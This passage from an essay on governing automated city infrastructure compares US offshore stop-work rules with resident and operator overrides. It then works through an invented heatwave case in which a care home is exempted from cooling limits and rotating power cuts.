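A city could correct this by giving residents a role in each layer. They would oversee their own devices in real time, sit on a board that examines patterns, and have a right to an answer when they report a breach. The framework is a reasonable way to organise these roles, but there is little evidence that it reduces harm. Its creators tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but did not measure the results. The hiring exercise exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other, which is a good reason to name one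 person for each decision.

### Anyone may stop work, and one person restarts it

American offshore oil rules give many people the power to stop work but have a single final authority. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the offshore safety regulator, added both provisions in 2013 through *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, three years after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers.

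Under section 250.1930 of the current federal regulations (eCFR), companies must give all personnel the responsibility and authority to stop work, or refuse a task, when there is an "imminent risk or danger", meaning a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Workers don't have to prove that an accident would have happened, and the company must protect them from reprisal.

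Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, because dropping a load halfway through a lift could be worse than finishing the lift.

Only the person with "ultimate work authority" can let the job resume, after deciding that the danger has passed or never existed. She must write down the decision as soon as practical. Under section 250.1931, everyone on a facility must know who holds this authority, including when it passes to somebody else. If several rigs are working together, the company must name one person to hold it for the whole operation. In an emergency, the person with this authority may take whatever action she judges most effective.

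This arrangement avoids the confusion at Überlingen because a stop takes effect at once and one named person decides when it ends. A worker who thinks the job has restarted too soon can report unsafe conditions, but section 250.1930 gives her no appeal against the restart. Section 250.104 of the eCFR allows appeals against decisions under BSEE's regulations, but a restart is the company's own decision.

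### Whether workers use the power

There is little direct evidence on whether offshore workers feel confident enough to stop a job or whether managers listen to them. Energy Voice, a trade publication, noted that very few researchers had studied either question. In 50 safety audits from late 2020 to late 2023, most findings concerned four parts of companies' safety programmes other than stop-work authority, including hazard analysis and operating procedures (BSEE, 2024). Stop-work authority may have featured less only because companies had the right paperwork, though BSEE's *Safety Alert 381* lists job safety analyses that lacked the required stop-work statement.

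Fear of punishment is a plausible deterrent. The National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018) records a talk on the Deepwater Horizon by Donald Holmstrom, a former official of the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents. In a review shortly before the explosion, only 46.3% of participants felt they could report a risky situation they had caused without fear of reprisal. The question was about admitting a mistake, so the answers don't show how many would have stopped somebody else's job. But one worker had seen colleagues fired after someone wrote a bad safety card about them, and others may have learned from such cases to keep quiet.

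The board recommended letting workers take unresolved disputes over stopping work to the regulator, which would fill the gap in section 250.1930. According to the National Academies, another speaker at the workshop observed that employees in the Gulf of Mexico tended not to question authority. Experts interviewed for Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* said workers may also fear ostracism, or know that another department will have to speed up to make up for lost production.

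Fieldwork at a water utility provides better evidence of what people do. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports three months of fieldwork in which a researcher rode along with six repair crews. A crew stopped at least one job on more than half of the days observed. Operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, often because another crew had better tools or more people.

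These figures count any job that a crew didn't finish as planned, and few of those jobs were emergency stops. But the figures show that stopping was easy because the crews didn't have to justify their decisions and knew that somebody else could finish the work. They were more reluctant to stop if customers had no water, if they had already dug a hole, or if no replacement crew was available.

Crews' decisions to stop work depended less on written rules than on whether there was another way to do the job. All but one of the crews said their checklists contained items that were impossible to follow, but they carried on because the next crew would have had the same difficulty. The researcher saw a checklist requirement lead to a stop only once, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor. Stopping made that job safer because the crew could then arrange for a railway observer. Weber, MacGregor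 and colleagues (2018) similarly found, in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, that stopping depends on the circumstances and not just on a worker's willingness.

Six crews at one utility are a small sample, and a burst water pipe differs from an oil well. Still, the finding suggests that cities should put at least as much effort into fallbacks as into announcing who may use them. An engineer who can switch to a tested timetable has a much easier decision than one who can only turn the signals off.

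### Does the comparison work for cities?

A resident of an overheated flat, like a rig worker who sees a cracked hose, may notice danger before anyone in charge does, and should be able to stop it without first proving her case. But rig crews are trained, know one another and are usually stopping work that can wait, whereas city residents depend on the service they would be stopping.

Giving more people the power to stop a system also leads to more mistaken stops. Suppose each person makes one mistaken stop every ten years. A rig with 100 workers would have ten a year, which is probably tolerable. A city of 500,000 people would have 50,000 a year, or about 137 a day. If each one stopped the controller for the whole city, the controller would hardly ever run.

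Residents could still have a stop control that affects only their own home. They could then make 137 mistaken stops a day without disturbing anyone much, except during a shortage. When a resident complains about shared equipment, an engineer should inspect it and decide whether to stop the system.

Stop-work authority also works poorly for slow harm. A pedestrian who waits 90 seconds to cross faces no imminent danger, so her wait would never meet the offshore standard, even if long waits kept her at home for years. She needs somebody in the systemic layer to examine the pattern of long waits.

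### Five criteria for dividing authority

Authority should depend first on who can act in time, because the power to override a system is useless to anyone who can't use it soon enough. If nobody can act fast enough, as with a protective relay, people have to set the limits in advance.

If an override is easy to reverse, more people can be allowed to use it, and on weaker evidence. However, waiting may cause irreversible harm. A utility can reconnect a feeder in minutes, but if it delays, someone may die of heatstroke.

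The person with the best information should normally decide. If two people each have part of the information, such as a nurse who knows her patients and a dispatcher who knows the network, the city needs a quick way for them to talk.

People should have a say if they would be harmed by the automated system's decision or by overriding it. The main difference between turning up a building's cooling on an ordinary day and exempting a street from rotating power cuts is that the exemption shifts the cuts onto residents of other streets.

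Whoever makes a decision should answer only for the mistakes they had the time and information to avoid. Otherwise a dispatcher may take the blame for a list of feeders that someone else drew up.

| Decision | Time available | Who has the information | Who bears a mistake | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool one home | Minutes to hours | The occupant | Mostly the occupant | The occupant |
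| Cut a feeder in a shortage | Seconds to minutes | The dispatcher | Its customers, or the whole region | The dispatcher, from an approved list |
| Change signal priorities | Weeks | Engineers and pedestrians | Pedestrians and drivers | Engineers, subject to a board's hold |
| Choose which sites to protect | Months | Utilities, health services and residents | Every district | The regulator, after public comment |

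The criteria conflict in the last three rows, so no single party should control the whole decision. The offshore rules divide a decision by letting one person stop the work and another restart it. A city can also have a regulator draw up the options and an operator choose among them. Weighing the criteria still requires judgement.

### A heatwave evening

An invented case shows how this might work. It is 5 p.m. on a Tuesday in July and 38°C outside. A power station has failed and will take at least a week to repair, and the city's utility is 40 megawatts short until 10 p.m. The utility limits cooling for 30,000 customers by blocking thermostat settings below 26°C. If each customer saves one kilowatt, the shortfall drops to 10 megawatts. To cover that, the utility must keep two 5-megawatt feeders off at any time, choosing them from a rota of 20 and switching each off for an hour.

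One customer is a care home with 60 residents, whose owner enrolled it in the cooling scheme. The limit saves 50 kilowatts there. A city can't normally give orders to a private utility, so the state's utilities commission has approved the arrangement below in advance.

One minute after the power station fails, the grid's automatic controls have already responded, and nobody should be able to stop them. At the care home, a nurse sees that a frail resident is getting too hot and presses a button to release the building from the limit on cooling. The release should take effect at once, without requiring proof of need, because it reduces the utility's saving from the scheme by less than 0.2%, while a delay could kill someone.

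Other customers can release their thermostats too. If 15% do, the scheme's saving might fall from 30 megawatts to between 16.5 and 25.5, depending on how hard their air conditioners then run. The utility would then have to switch off three to five feeders at a time instead of two. The commission should have made the utility plan for this before the summer.

At 6 p.m. the care home's feeder is next on the rota for power cuts. The nurse's button won't help once the power is off, so the manager calls the utility's emergency number. The dispatcher may skip the feeder if she cuts another with the same load, but she can't reduce the total cut that the grid operator has ordered. She skips it for four hours, the same limit that Mushkani's scheme sets for an operator stop.

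Ten of the 20 feeders have to lose power for an hour each that evening. Skipping one raises the chance of an outage for each of the others from 50% to about 53%. That increase is small enough to justify protecting 60 frail people. But skipping five would raise the chance to 67%, so the dispatcher shouldn't be able to grant lasting exemptions on her own.

If no other feeder is available, she has to cut the power. She should first warn the home and ask the city to send a generator or move the residents, unless waiting would endanger the whole grid.

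The power station is still out of service on Friday. A city official reads the dispatcher's log and hears from the care home and from customers on the other feeders. She can extend the home's exemption for up to 72 hours, or end it if the home now has a reliable generator. If the utility's software keeps picking the same districts, she can also pause the software and require the fixed rota.

After one month, the civic board asks why an owner could enrol a care home without consulting its residents. The board can pause that part of the scheme for up to 30 days while the utility rewrites the terms. The pause is then replaced by the commission's decision on whether to add care homes to the permanent list of protected sites, and how hot any building may get before its thermostat unlocks.

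Everyone involved needs to know in advance which command wins:

| Conflict | Which command prevails | When it expires | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling limit against the nurse's release | The release, in that building only | When the evening's limit ends | The commission, if the utility alleges misuse |
| Dispatcher's cut against the home's request | The cut | When the rota moves on | The city official, before the next evening |
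| City's exemption against the rota | The exemption, unless the grid is about to fail | After 72 hours at most | The commission, at the request of the home or other customers |
| Board's hold against the utility's policy | The hold, except for up to four hours in an emergency | After 30 days, or when the commission decides | The commission, then a court |

The emergency exceptions let the dispatcher make the final decision when the network is at risk. She should have to report each use to the commission within a day, so that exceptions don't become a routine way to ignore the city or the board. Nobody should punish the nurse for an honest release that proves unnecessary. If the feeder list left out the care home by mistake, the utility and the commission should be held responsible, not the dispatcher who followed the list.

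Appeals also need a rule for what happens while they are pending. The nurse's release should stand, because it affects other people very little. A dispatcher's cut should stand too, because an hour is too short for a hearing and reversing the cut would black out another street. For the exemption, the official should have to answer within 24 hours. If she doesn't, the exemption should continue until she does, because continuing it only slightly raises each other feeder's chance of losing power for an hour, while ending it could kill one of the home's residents.
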